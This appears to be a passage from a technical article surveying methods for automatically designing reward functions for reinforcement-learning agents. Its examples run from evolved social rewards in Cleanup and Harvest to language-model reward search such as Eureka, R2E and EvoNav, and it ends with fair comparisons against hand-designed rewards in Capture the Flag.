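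Shared networks solved the problem because a network that encouraged free riding could no longer score well by exploiting players with a different network. When everyone in a game uses the same network, the group total is five times the average individual return, so the two scores would rank the networks in the same order. Sharing therefore probably matters more than the switch to a group score. Wang and colleagues changed both at once, and also separated the two populations, so their experiments can't show how much each change helped. A useful test they did not run would give each player a different reward network and score each network by the group's total.

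Shared networks did about as well as an earlier hand-designed reward by Hughes and colleagues, which makes agents averse to unequal payoffs. Evolution removed the need to specify that aversion, but people still decided that the reward should depend on other players' earnings. The players also had perfect information about those earnings, which real systems often lack. The shaded bands on the curves show variation among agents in a population. These agents share ancestors, so the bands don't show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

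### What the shared rewards encouraged

Evolution produced different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended near zero, and Wang and colleagues concluded that finding other agents' success rewarding was enough. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, which may have let the reward discourage overpicking.

In an invented example, S is the total of the five recent earnings, and the two hidden units give a reward of S minus twice any amount by which S exceeds 10. The reward is 5 when S is 5, rises to 10 when S is 10, and falls back to 5 when S is 15, so it encourages the group to earn more only until S reaches 10.

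The retrospective version worked better and more steadily than the prospective one, probably because agents had to learn good estimates of future reward before the prospective inputs were useful. In Harvest, the retrospective shared networks also led to very equal returns and less tagging than the prospective or individual ones. Returns in Cleanup were less equal even when the group did well, which makes sense because a good division of labour may leave one player cleaning while the others eat.

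### Should teammates have different rewards?

Giving teammates different internal rewards may help them take on different jobs, even when they share the same goal. Bingyao Liu (not the Liu of the soccer study), Singh and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (2012), using pairs of agents that could not communicate. They extended the optimal-reward framework of Singh and colleagues from one agent to a team.

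In their Food-Shelter game, food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter breaks with probability 0.3 on each step. The team gets 1 point for gathering food and loses 1 on each step that the shelter is broken. Ideally, one agent gathers while the other stays to repair the shelter. In Pursuit, both agents have to trap a prey in a corner of a 5 by 5 grid, and neither has an obvious special role.

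Each agent's internal reward is the team reward plus θ_i(1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the agent was last in its current location. A positive θ_i encourages an agent to go where it hasn't been lately. The agents choose actions by simulating possible futures two to eight steps ahead, and adjust θ_i by following an estimated gradient of the team's return.

Liu, Singh and colleagues compared the plain team reward with one learned θ for both agents and with a separate θ for each. Averaged over 100 trials, this was the order:

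| Game | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-Shelter | Separate learned rewards | One shared learned reward, slightly behind | Plain team reward, far behind |
| Pursuit | One shared learned reward | Separate learned rewards | Plain team reward |

Teammates did better with different rewards only when the task called for different jobs. In Food-Shelter, one agent usually learned a θ near zero and stayed at the shelter, while the other learned a small positive θ and went looking for food. Runs without this split scored lower. In Pursuit, the two agents usually learned similar values, and runs in which their values differed did worse.

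In principle, separate rewards can do at least as well as a shared one, since both agents can have the same θ. Their lower score in Pursuit must therefore come from the difficulty of learning them. A shared θ is one number rather than two and draws on both agents' experience, which probably makes learning steadier.

At every limit on computing time per decision, agents did better when they used some of that time to learn rewards than when they used all of it to plan with the team reward. Agents with the team reward specialised just as well, or better, once they could plan far enough ahead. As with thirst in the grid world, a different reward mainly helped agents that were limited in some way.

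### Learning each teammate's reward by gradient

*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to agents with neural networks in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. It adapts the single-agent method from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018). Each agent i has a policy with parameters θ_i and a learned reward with parameters η_i. The agent trains on the team's reward plus λ times its own learned reward, where λ is 0.01.

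The method alternates between two updates:

θ_i′ = θ_i + α·∇ log π_i(a_i | o_i)·A_i

η_i′ = η_i + β·(∂J/∂θ_i′)·(∂θ_i′/∂η_i)

In the first update, o_i is the agent's observation, a_i is its action, and A_i measures how much better than expected that action turned out, counting both rewards. The update makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. In the second, J is the team's expected return from the game alone. This update calculates how a change in the learned reward would have changed the policy, and whether that policy change would have helped the team. The step sizes are α and β.

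For example, suppose that slightly raising the reward for retreating when badly hurt makes a soldier retreat more often, and that more retreating raises the team's return. Both factors are then positive, so the second update raises the reward for retreating. If more retreating lowered the team's return, the update would lower that reward.

This method calculates which way to adjust the reward, whereas population-based training makes random changes and tests them in matches. It needs no population of teams and can adjust far more reward parameters than the 13 in Capture the Flag. However, it evaluates a reward by the effect of a single policy update, so it may miss a reward that helps only after thousands of games.

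Du and colleagues tested the method on four maps, with teams ranging from three soldiers to eight units of two types. They compared it with independent learners, learners with a central critic (a network that estimates returns for the whole team), and COMA and QMIX, two established methods for dividing credit among teammates. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, which published the work, found clear improvements on these maps but asked for other kinds of task. One noted that many of the learned reward curves overlapped and asked whether the agents really had different motives. None of the competing methods learned a single reward for the whole team, so the results cannot show whether separate rewards were better than a shared one.

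### Newer work on individual and social rewards

Later methods kept LIIR's individual rewards but changed how agents use them. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaced the weighted sum of team and individual rewards with a neural network that combines them differently as the situation changes, and it outperformed several other methods in StarCraft II battles. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added human expertise to the learned rewards.

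*Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) introduces some competition within a cooperative team. Its learned rewards rank teammates against each other to encourage them to act differently, and a constraint keeps this ranking aligned with the reward from the game. It reports better results than existing methods. Competition is easier to justify here than in Cleanup because the whole team still shares an underlying goal.

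These methods still require researchers to make some choices by hand. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers combined the game's reward with a learned reward and a curiosity bonus. They chose the three weights by grid search, and the best combination had two weights of 0.495 and one of 0.01.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, 2026) studies agents that each maximise their own return. A leader offers them side payments and tries to get good collective behaviour at low cost. Wei proves that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the payments bring no further improvement, though a better set of payments may exist.

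Other researchers still design social motives by hand. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), two agents with fixed weights on altruism and fairness collected significantly more apples in Cleanup than the baselines. Agents that were only averse to inequality also shared the apples more evenly, but mainly because the free rider left some for its partner rather than because the pair cleaned more. An outer loop that selected for equality alone could likewise favor agents that share more evenly without cleaning more.

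*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier language models on open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and none fully resolved either dilemma. Agents saw only their own apples, so they could credit a good result to their harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

### Scoring by agent, team or group

We can also use the five-player example to compare the three main choices of fitness. The last column shows how the score changes when a reward that teaches cleaning replaces one that doesn't.

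| Fitness | How it works | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Per agent | Each agent has its own reward, scored by its own payoff | −2 |
| Per team | Each agent has its own reward, scored by the total of the team it plays in | +6 |
| Per group | All members have the same reward, scored by their total | +30 |

Per-agent fitness is the least noisy and gives every player a separate score in every game. It suits tasks where one agent's success doesn't come at the others' expense, or where matchmaking can reliably group cooperators. An agent that can fake the signal of cooperativeness would undermine that matchmaking.

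Measuring fitness per team is the natural choice when teammates share the result, as in Capture the Flag. It also allows teammates to have different rewards, which helped in Food-Shelter. Its main weakness is that an agent with a poor reward can score well because its partners are good, so each agent needs many games with varied teammates.

Fitness per group suits social dilemmas. Each game tests only one reward instead of five, but the difference in score between two rewards is five times as large as with fitness per team. If the totals are equally noisy, telling two rewards apart by a given margin takes roughly 25 times fewer games, which more than makes up for testing them one at a time. However, all members get the same reward function, even if their jobs differ.

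A designer who needs both cooperation and specialised roles could evolve a set of rewards, one per role, and score the set by the group's total return. No reward could then spread by making its player exploit the others. With networks like Wang and colleagues', however, five roles would require evolving 70 numbers instead of 14. The total also doesn't reflect how returns are divided, so a set could score well even if one player cleaned constantly and earned nothing. If that is unacceptable, the fitness has to include the lowest individual return as well.

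## Other automatic ways to find a reward function

Population-based training (PBT) adjusts a reward while agents are still learning from it. In Capture the Flag, it could only rescale 13 weights on events that people had chosen. Other methods train a new agent for each candidate reward, or calculate how a small change to the reward would affect the agent's next update. More recently, researchers have had language models write the reward as code. Most of these studies used single robots or one-player games, where an agent's score doesn't depend on what the rest of a population has learned.

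### Training a new agent for every candidate

Singh and colleagues could try all 3,240 rewards on their list because each reward was defined by only four numbers. Thirteen weights with ten possible values each would give ten trillion combinations.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, replaced the exhaustive list with genetic programming, which keeps a population of short programs, scores them, and makes new ones by altering good programs or swapping parts between them. Here each program calculates a reward from the agent's state, and its score depends on how well an agent does at the task after learning from that reward. The aim was to find rewards that teach an agent better than the obvious reward for the task.

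The project used PushGP, a system whose programs can in principle express any computable function. Because the programs can use every variable in the state, people don't have to guess which ones matter. In Singh and colleagues' grid world, for example, nobody would have needed to suggest that the reward might depend on thirst. But there are vastly more programs than tables of weights, and testing each candidate still requires training an agent with it.

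In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) kept the terms of existing rewards and searched only for better weights. They used four tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator from the soccer study: travelling with a four-legged body, a two-legged body and a humanoid, and getting the humanoid to stand up. The standard humanoid reward gives points for speed and staying alive, and subtracts points for effort and hard impacts.

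The search was black-box, meaning it used only the weights tried so far and their scores. The first 100 agents trained from scratch with random weights. As each one finished, Faust and colleagues measured its performance over 50 trials. They then used a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the weights for the next agent. The search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, so it took about ten times as long as a single training run. With SAC, one of the two learning algorithms they tried, each agent trained for 2 million steps, for a total of up to 2 billion.

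The best of 1,000 agents will usually beat a single agent with a hand-tuned reward, even if the weights make no difference, because some agents do well by chance. Faust and colleagues therefore also used the same tool to search over learning settings, such as the learning rate, while leaving the reward unchanged. The soccer study lacked this kind of comparison. Reward search beat the search over learning settings on all four tasks with SAC. With PPO, the other learning algorithm, it did so only on the two-legged and humanoid travelling tasks. Its biggest gain was 489%, for the travelling humanoid with SAC and distance as the objective. Both searches beat the standard reward with default settings.

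Faust and colleagues also varied the outer objective, running the search once with a simple measure (distance travelled or height reached) and once with the standard hand-tuned reward. On most tasks the two gave similar results, but the humanoid travelled furthest when they selected for distance. In the standing-up task, selecting on the standard reward produced a humanoid that repeatedly jumped and fell, while selecting on height produced one that rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling. So a designer may be able to state a simple goal and let the search set the reward weights, but should still check how the agent behaves.

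Scoring agents only after they finish training has two advantages over PBT. First, it gives slow learners time to improve. In some of these tasks, agents with evolved rewards learned more slowly than the others and reached their best performance very late, and PBT might have replaced them long before that. Second, each agent learns from one reward throughout training, so its score can't reflect skills inherited from an agent with a different reward.

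These advantages require much more training. In Capture the Flag, 1,000 agents playing 450,000 games each would take more than 4,000 years of game time, about 33 times as much as the population of 30. The agents would also need comparable opponents, or a candidate could score well only because it had trained and played against weak agents.

Splitting the search into stages can save computation. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) first kept the robot's network fixed and searched for reward weights that helped the robot reach its goals. It then kept the best reward and searched for a better network. Tuning everything at once would have taken far more trials, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. But the second stage scored networks by the chosen reward rather than by whether the robot reached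 its goal, so it could have magnified any flaw in that reward.

### Meta-gradients

The approach that takes the least computation uses a meta-gradient instead of comparing agents. LIIR used this calculation to adjust each StarCraft II soldier's learned reward after every update of the soldier's policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh derived the single-agent version in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. Earlier gradient methods for learning rewards worked only with agents that plan by simulating possible futures.

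Take a game with a single decision. The agent chooses action a, the game pays G, and the learned reward adds r(a), which depends on parameters η. With learning rate α and a weight λ on the learned reward, the policy parameters θ change to

θ′ = θ + α·(G + λ·r(a))·∇log π_θ(a).

The last factor is the direction that makes a more likely. Only λ·r(a) depends on η, so by the chain rule the effect of η on the expected payoff J is

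dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′)·(dθ′/dη) ≈ [G·∇log π_θ′(a)] · [αλ·∇log π_θ(a)] · dr(a)/dη.

The two gradients of log π point in almost the same direction because one update barely changes the policy, so the expression's sign depends mainly on G. An action's learned reward goes up if the action gained points and down if it lost them. In longer games, the discounted sum of future learned rewards replaces r(a), so a reward at one step can also affect how the agent learns from earlier actions.

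Strictly, the first bracket requires new games played with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by reusing the old games and reweighting them by how much more or less likely each action had become. The method therefore needs only one agent and no extra games, although the agent must train a second network for the reward.

The same equation shows why the method is short-sighted. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose A, which gives a reward of 1, or B, which gives 0, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. If the agent has just chosen A, one extra point of learned reward for A raises the probability of choosing A in the next game by only about 0.0001. The method adjusts the learned reward based on this immediate change. If a reward for attacking in Capture the Flag made agents lose more flags at first but win more after 1,000 updates, the meta-gradient would reduce that reward from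 the start.

The method also works poorly when the game rarely gives rewards. G is the discounted sum of the game's rewards. If Capture the Flag rewarded only the final result, G would be almost zero at the start of a match under the usual discount, and the learned reward for early actions would hardly change. The designer could use Quake's points as the game's rewards, but the method would then learn a reward for scoring points instead of winning. PBT avoids this problem because it selects agents based only on which ones win.

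Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, which give points much more often. They chose games where the standard agent learned well but still had room to improve, and trained each agent five times for 50 million steps. They also compared the method with a hand-designed alternative, a small constant bonus for every step the agent stayed alive. Across the Atari games and a few MuJoCo tasks, the learned reward helped on most but not all.

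The Atari comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried six values for the weight λ and four for another new setting and plotted the best results, while the standard agent kept its existing settings. A search over all 24 combinations would also use up much of the computation the method saves.

Meta-gradients can also adjust parts of learning other than the reward. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the update rule, which determines how an agent learns from its experience, whatever reward it receives.

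### Eureka and reward code

A language model can propose larger changes than a 20% adjustment or a gradient step. It can add a term, make a penalty depend on distance, or remove a term that doesn't help. Its training data probably include many examples of reward functions, so it doesn't have to start from random code.

*Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, established the usual procedure:

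1. Give the language model a description of the task and the code that defines what the agent observes.
2. Have it write a batch of reward functions.
3. Train a policy on each one.
4. Score each policy by a separate measure of success, such as forward speed.
5. Give the model the best reward function and a summary of its training results, and ask for an improved batch.

This method again has an inner loop and an outer loop. Reinforcement learning never uses the measure of success directly, and the language model replaces random mutation. The full title of *Eureka* describes the result as "human-level reward design".

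Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, reran Eureka with a newer language model, Qwen3-Max, and compared the resulting rewards with those written by the researchers who built the test environments. They also addressed a weakness in Eureka's loop. Eureka builds on the best reward from the latest batch, so one bad batch can lose the progress from earlier ones.

R2E keeps the five best rewards from the whole search. It starts with 16 unconstrained attempts and then gives the language model one of three roles for each new candidate. An Explorer looks for unusual ideas. A Guardian makes careful adjustments to the current best reward, such as rescaling a term that dominates the others. An Evolver combines two rewards from the top five and varies the result. Explorers produce 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth.

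On a robot-hand task, Explorers' rewards averaged a score of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for Guardians' and 17.7 for Evolvers'. Explorers' scores also varied the most, as one would expect if they take bigger risks. Chang and colleagues tested removing each role on two tasks, and removing any one of them made the final result worse on both.

Each search trained 80 policies, and Eureka was allowed the same number. Chang and colleagues then used the best reward to retrain from five random seeds, which reduces the chance that one lucky run decides the result. In the table below, 0 is the result of training with a reward for success alone, and 1 is the result with the human-written reward. The values for each task come from the published scores.

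| Task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Anymal | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| AllegroHand | 1.70 | 2.07 |
| FrankaCabinet | 3.10 | 8.13 |
| ShadowHand | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Average | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| Average without FrankaCabinet | 1.13 | 1.36 |

R2E did better than the human-written rewards on all six tasks, although its lead on Anymal, a walking robot, was negligible. Eureka clearly beat them on three tasks, roughly matched them on Ant and Anymal, and did worse on ShadowHand. Most of R2E's average lead comes from FrankaCabinet, where R2E reached 1 on the task's scale and the human-written reward reached only 0.12. Without that task, R2E's average lead over the human-written rewards falls from 149% to 36%.

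The size of the search also mattered. On Ant, the human-written reward led to a score of 6.33. R2E reached 4.83 after 16 candidates, 5.76 after 48 and 7.26 after 80, so stopping at 48 would have left it below the human-written reward. With 24 candidates per round instead of 16, the score rose to 7.98. The human designers may not have refined their rewards nearly as much, so these results compare an extensive search with an existing reward, rather than with the best reward a person could write.

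Chang and colleagues also tested two other searches that use language models. RF-Agent, which organises its attempts as a tree, averaged 2.15 on the same scale, and an automated version of REvolve averaged 1.85. The original REvolve uses human feedback and rates behaviour with a system based on Elo, the kind of rating used in Capture the Flag.

### Fixing the weights

A language model can write sensible reward terms and still get their weights badly wrong. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates writing the terms from choosing their weights. A language model writes one reward term for each requirement, and a separate call to the model checks the code. The model then uses a summary of the training results to propose five new sets of weights at a time.

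In one test, the penalty for using energy started 500 times too large. The search needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements, or about 26 training runs if each set of weights requires one. Correcting the penalty by reducing its weight 20% at a time would take 28 reductions, more than PBT was likely to make to any one weight in Capture the Flag. The language model could use the summary to identify which term was out of proportion and make a larger change to its weight.

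A smaller language model needed 8.6 rounds on average. Each result comes from only five repetitions, and Xie and colleagues did not compare against a human-written reward.

### Cheap tests before full training

Training a policy for every candidate reward function takes far more computation than any other part of these searches. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) tried to reject poor candidates earlier. Their robot has to cross a 12 by 12 metre area with up to 20 people and reach its goal without collisions. The people avoid one another but don't react to the robot.

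EvoNav tests rewards in three stages, with eight candidates in each generation or round.

| Stage | Test | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the reward's ranking of recorded journeys with a ranking by simple rules | 10 generations, with no training |
| 2 | Train a small policy for 8,000 steps | 16 rounds, or 128 short trainings |
| 3 | Train the full policy for 10 million steps | 3 rounds, or 24 full trainings |

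The first stage uses 100 scenarios, each with ten recorded journeys. At each moment, simple rules rank the ten journeys by success first, then by progress, then by collisions. The candidate reward ranks the same journeys by the total reward they would have earned so far. The candidate's score is the average correlation between the two rankings. If it gives the most reward to journeys that end in collisions, its score will be low. A whole generation takes only minutes on an ordinary processor. In the later stages, the language model receives the policies' actual results, such as success rates and travel times, and uses them to revise each reward.

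A similar first test in Capture the Flag could check whether a reward gives more to the winners of recorded matches. It would reject some bad rewards with little compute, but it could also reject good ones because it favours rewards that resemble the goal. Singh and colleagues' penalty for thirst, for example, was useful even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Similarly, a reward for standing near the flag might look irrelevant in matches between experts but still help a beginner.

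Zhao and colleagues used the same policy network and training method for every reward. The human-written reward came from CrowdNav++, an earlier navigation system. CARD is a language-model method that filters candidate rewards before using them for training. These are the results when people could change their goals partway through a journey.

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
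|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

Eureka did worse than the human-written reward here, unlike in most of Chang and colleagues' tasks. EvoNav had the fewest collisions, but its robot spent nearly twice as much time in people's predicted paths as the robot with the human-written reward, and almost three times as much when people were more predictable. A designer who cared about courtesy as well as safety might still prefer the human-written reward.

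The size of EvoNav's advantage is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of language models, Zhao and colleagues give the human-written reward a success rate of 84.3% instead of 89.4%, and EvoNav 91.2% instead of 93.2%. All five language models scored above 84.3%, but two scored below 89.4%.

EvoNav cost $4.81 per search, compared with $18.02 for CARD, mainly because it used 9.2 hours of GPU time instead of 36. The savings depend on whether cheap tests pick out the rewards that do best in full training. Zhao and colleagues show that performance was similarly distributed across the three stages, but different rewards could have done well in each stage. A correlation between the rewards' ranks in successive stages would be better evidence.

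Stopping early also indicates what each stage contributes. The best reward from the first stage, chosen without any training, reached 90.1% success, only slightly above the human-written reward. The second stage raised this to 92.9%. The third stage added just 0.3 points. It reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

A table of weights couldn't express the evolved rewards. They penalise closeness to people more sharply as the distance shrinks, and they put more weight on heading straight for the goal when the robot is nearly there. Because the rewards are code, people can check them for mistakes. In the starting reward that Zhao and colleagues printed, for example, the last line seems intended to reward progress towards the goal, but it subtracts the length of the robot's last step from its distance from its starting point, so the result doesn't depend on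 the goal's position.

### An evolved formula for imitation learning

A search can also produce a general formula for turning a measurement into reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) looked for such a formula for agents that learn by imitating an expert.

In this kind of training, one network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output x estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often the expert takes a given action in a given situation than the agent does. The value of x is zero when both take the action equally often and negative when the agent takes it more often. A reward-assignment function converts x into a reward. Researchers had derived several such functions from different mathematical measures of the gap between expert and agent.

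Chirra and colleagues started with four of these human-designed functions and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly combine pairs of functions into new ones. They trained an agent with each candidate and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. Testing 200 candidates took three hours on a small version of the game Space Invaders. The table compares the winner with the four originals, using values calculated from the formulas.

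| Function | Formula | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | x | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| GAIL | ln(1 + eˣ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| FAIRL | −x·eˣ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 |
| Evolved | 0.5·sigmoid(x)·(tanh(x) + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The evolved function always gives a reward between 0 and 1. It gives almost no reward at x = −2, where Chirra and colleagues found the behaviour of nearly random agents, while GAIL still gives some there. AIRL and GAIL-heuristic give mostly negative rewards, which probably explains their poor results in the small Atari-style games, since an agent can avoid further penalties by ending the game early.

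On Space Invaders, the evolved function brought the agent's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, and raised its score by 12.5%. It also beat all four originals on two other small games that the search hadn't used. On five MuJoCo tasks, it had the best average, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. Chirra and colleagues also tried five methods of training the network that distinguishes the agent from the expert, and the evolved function beat GAIL with three of them.

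Repeating the whole search produced functions with very similar shapes. A third search, on a different game, ended with the same function among its top five. Separate searches that agree are much stronger evidence than a single one, because an accident in one search is unlikely to recur in another.

The formula transfers between games because x means roughly the same thing in each, unlike a weight for picking up a flag. But the formula stays fixed throughout training, so its emphasis can't change as the agent improves. Chirra and colleagues suggest functions that depend on the stage of training, which would restore some of PBT's flexibility.

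### Language models and multi-agent rewards

In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a reward for a team of 30 simulated robots. The robots have to spread evenly over a target shape, such as a letter, without colliding. Each robot can sense only its surroundings and has no assigned position.

The model analyses the task, writes the reward and then checks its own code, without repeated rounds of training and scoring. The reward is 1 if a robot is inside the shape, avoids collisions and has finished exploring the nearby free space, and 0 otherwise. The model also writes a simple policy that moves robots into the shape, keeps them apart and matches their movements to their neighbours'. During training, a penalty discourages the robots from straying far from this policy.

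Averaged over all 26 letters, the robots trained with the language model's reward covered 58.4% of the shape. A controller that experts designed by hand, without learning, covered 58.2%, and robots trained with a human-written reward covered 56.3%. But the robots with the human-written reward didn't have the simple policy to guide them, so this comparison can't show that the language model wrote a better reward.

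Zhu and colleagues' other results suggest that much of the gain came from the simple policy. Without it, training for the letter R took 1,360 episodes instead of 720, and the robots ended up less evenly spaced. For L and T, robots without it still collided after 4,000 episodes. A fair test would also give the simple policy to the robots with the human-written reward.

The language model also needed a lot of help. In 200 attempts, it wrote correct functions 68.5% of the time when given a list of ready-made functions and a series of guiding questions. Without the ready-made functions, this fell to 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its logic matched a solution they already had, which wouldn't be possible for a new task. One way to avoid needing a known solution would be to train agents with several candidate functions and score the results, as Eureka does.

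In a competitive game, the training score would also depend on the opponents. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by measuring exploitability, or how much players could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Unlike an Elo rating, exploitability doesn't depend on which opponents are in a population, but Li and colleagues could calculate it exactly only for fairly small games.

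Their study evolved algorithms for solving games such as simplified poker, but did not change the players' payoffs. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites program code and keeps the versions that score well. In a comparison with established algorithms, one of the evolved algorithms had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of that algorithm to see which ones mattered. On the four games used in the search, exploitability typically became about six times worse. On the other games, the simpler version was typically about 24% better than the original. Both figures come from the published logarithmic scores. Some of the evolved code was therefore useful only on the games it was selected for. The same could happen to a reward program selected on a few maps or opponents. Li and colleagues report only one search,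 so another might have produced different code.

### How the methods compare

The table sets these methods beside PBT, using the studies above as examples.

| Method | When the reward changes | Trainings in one search | How easy the reward is to read | Need for the environment's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT in Capture the Flag | During training | 30 agents, trained together | Easy: 13 weights | None, but it needs a list of events |
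| Genetic programming | Between trainings | At least one per program | Depends on the program's length | None, but it needs the state variables |
| Black-box search over weights | Between trainings | Up to 1,000 | Easy: a few weights | None, but it needs the reward terms |
| Meta-gradient | At every policy update | One, plus any used to choose settings | Hard: a neural network | None |
| Eureka and R2E | Between trainings | 80 in Chang and colleagues' tests | Fairly easy: commented code and named terms | The model needs the code for the observations |
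| EvoNav | Between trainings | 128 short and 24 full | Fairly easy | The model needs a description of the inputs |
| LAMARL | Never, once written | One | Easy: three conditions | The model needs a list of ready-made functions |

The number of trainings understates how many rewards PBT can try, because each agent may use many versions of the reward. It also doesn't reflect how much compute each training takes. Running eighty trainings may be practical for a simulated robot but not for an agent that plays 450,000 five-minute matches.

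For a long team game, combining methods may work better than using any one alone. A language model could suggest events that the designers of Capture the Flag left out, such as a tag on an opponent who is chasing a teammate. A quick test on recorded matches could catch code that doesn't run or gives absurd rewards, and PBT could then adjust the weights as the agents improve. None of the studies described here tried this combination. It would also let a language model choose the events and signs, which people chose in Capture the Flag, and that creates more opportunities for reward hacking.

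## Judging an evolved reward against a hand-designed one on performance

If agents with an evolved reward beat agents with a hand-designed one, the cause may be the reward, but it may also be a better network, more training, more varied opponents or a lucky run. Capture the Flag is a good case to examine because Jaderberg and colleagues trained several reduced versions of their agent as well as the full one.

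### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same network, learning algorithm, population size and number of training games for both rewards. The rewards also need access to the same events, because a designer could add by hand any that the hand-designed reward lacks.

A fair comparison also requires tuning the hand-designed reward, because evolution fits its reward to the learner during training. Even the overall scale of a reward affects learning, and evolution can scale its whole reward table up or down. The hand-designed reward should therefore have at least a single multiplier that PBT can adjust in the same way.

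A comparison at equal compute should count the runs a designer discards. A designer who trains four full populations to choose between four reward tables has used four times the compute of one evolved run. Evolving 13 weights adds almost no compute to a population that is training anyway. An evolved reward could therefore be the better choice even if a designer could eventually match it.

Agents from the same run aren't independent results, so the comparison needs several runs with each reward. If the reward made no difference, one evolved run would beat one hand-designed run half the time. With three runs of each, every evolved run would beat every hand-designed run 5% of the time by luck, and with five of each, about 0.4% of the time.

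The two populations should also face opponents that neither trained with. In a direct match, one may win because it happens to have met the other's style of play before.

### Five versions of the Capture the Flag agent

Jaderberg and colleagues compared their full agent, FTW ("For The Win"), with four simpler versions, all of which lacked its memory network with a fast and a slow part. In the two self-play versions, a single agent played with and against copies of itself, without PBT. The last column shows the average number of flags per match in fetch, a test of Capture the Flag without opponents.

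| Version | Agents in training | Reward | Fast and slow memory | Flags in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 | Match result only | No | – |
| Self-play with Quake's points | 1 | Quake's default points | No | 9 |
| PBT with Quake's points | 30 | Quake's default points | No | 14 |
| Evolved reward | 30 | Evolved table | No | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | 30 | Evolved table | Yes | 37 |

The best-known chart of the results, which Jaderberg and colleagues also used in their post for DeepMind, shows only the first two versions and the last. The full agent passes strong human players after about 180,000 games and reaches an Elo rating of almost 1600. Self-play with Quake's points levels off below strong humans, and self-play with the match result as the reward stays close to a random agent, at about 500. The gap between the full agent and self-play with Quake's points combines the effects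 of three changes: a population instead of one agent, an evolved reward instead of fixed points, and a different memory. The self-play versions probably also used far less compute, because they trained one policy instead of 30.

Comparing the third and fourth versions isolates the effect of the reward much better, because both used the same network, population and matchmaking. In fetch, the evolved reward raised the score from 14 flags to 23. Each of the three changes multiplied the score by about 1.6, and together they account for the fourfold difference between 9 and 37. By this measure, the reward contributed about a third of that difference.

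But fetch is an incomplete measure of the reward. Jaderberg and colleagues used it to test how well two copies of an agent cooperate while finding their way around a new map. It has no opponents to tag or defend a flag against, so it can't test whether the evolved penalties for opponents' captures improved defence. The agents had also never trained on fetch. When the researchers trained agents on it directly, with a reward of 1 for each pickup and capture, the version without the two-speed memory scored 30 flags and the version with it scored 44. A pair of Quake's scripted bots scored 14, the same as the agents that learned from Quake's points.

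The fetch scores come from 10,000 matches, so luck within matches matters little. Differences between training runs could matter a great deal. This is how the contrast between the third and fourth versions does on the conditions for a fair comparison:

| Condition | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|
| Same network and learning algorithm | Yes |
| Same population size and matchmaking | Yes |
| Same events in both rewards | No: six events have points in Quake, against 13 in the evolved table |
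| A tuned hand-designed reward | No: the game's default points |
| Several runs of each | One series on indoor maps and one on outdoor maps, with no repeats described |
| Opponents from outside both populations | Partly: both could face scripted bots, but people played only against agents with evolved rewards |

Both unmet conditions favour the evolved reward. One caption in the preprint calls the baseline "hand tuned", but according to the description of the experiments, it used the default Quake III Arena points. The game's makers designed these points to keep score for human players, who already want to win and don't need a penalty to teach them that conceding a flag is bad. Anyone designing a reward for a learning agent would probably have started by penalising the opponents' captures.

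An evolved table with 13 events beat an untuned one with six, at least in fetch. This result is useful to anyone who would otherwise use the score that comes with the game. The experiment doesn't show whether a few days of work on the hand-designed points would have closed the gap.

### How well do people design rewards?

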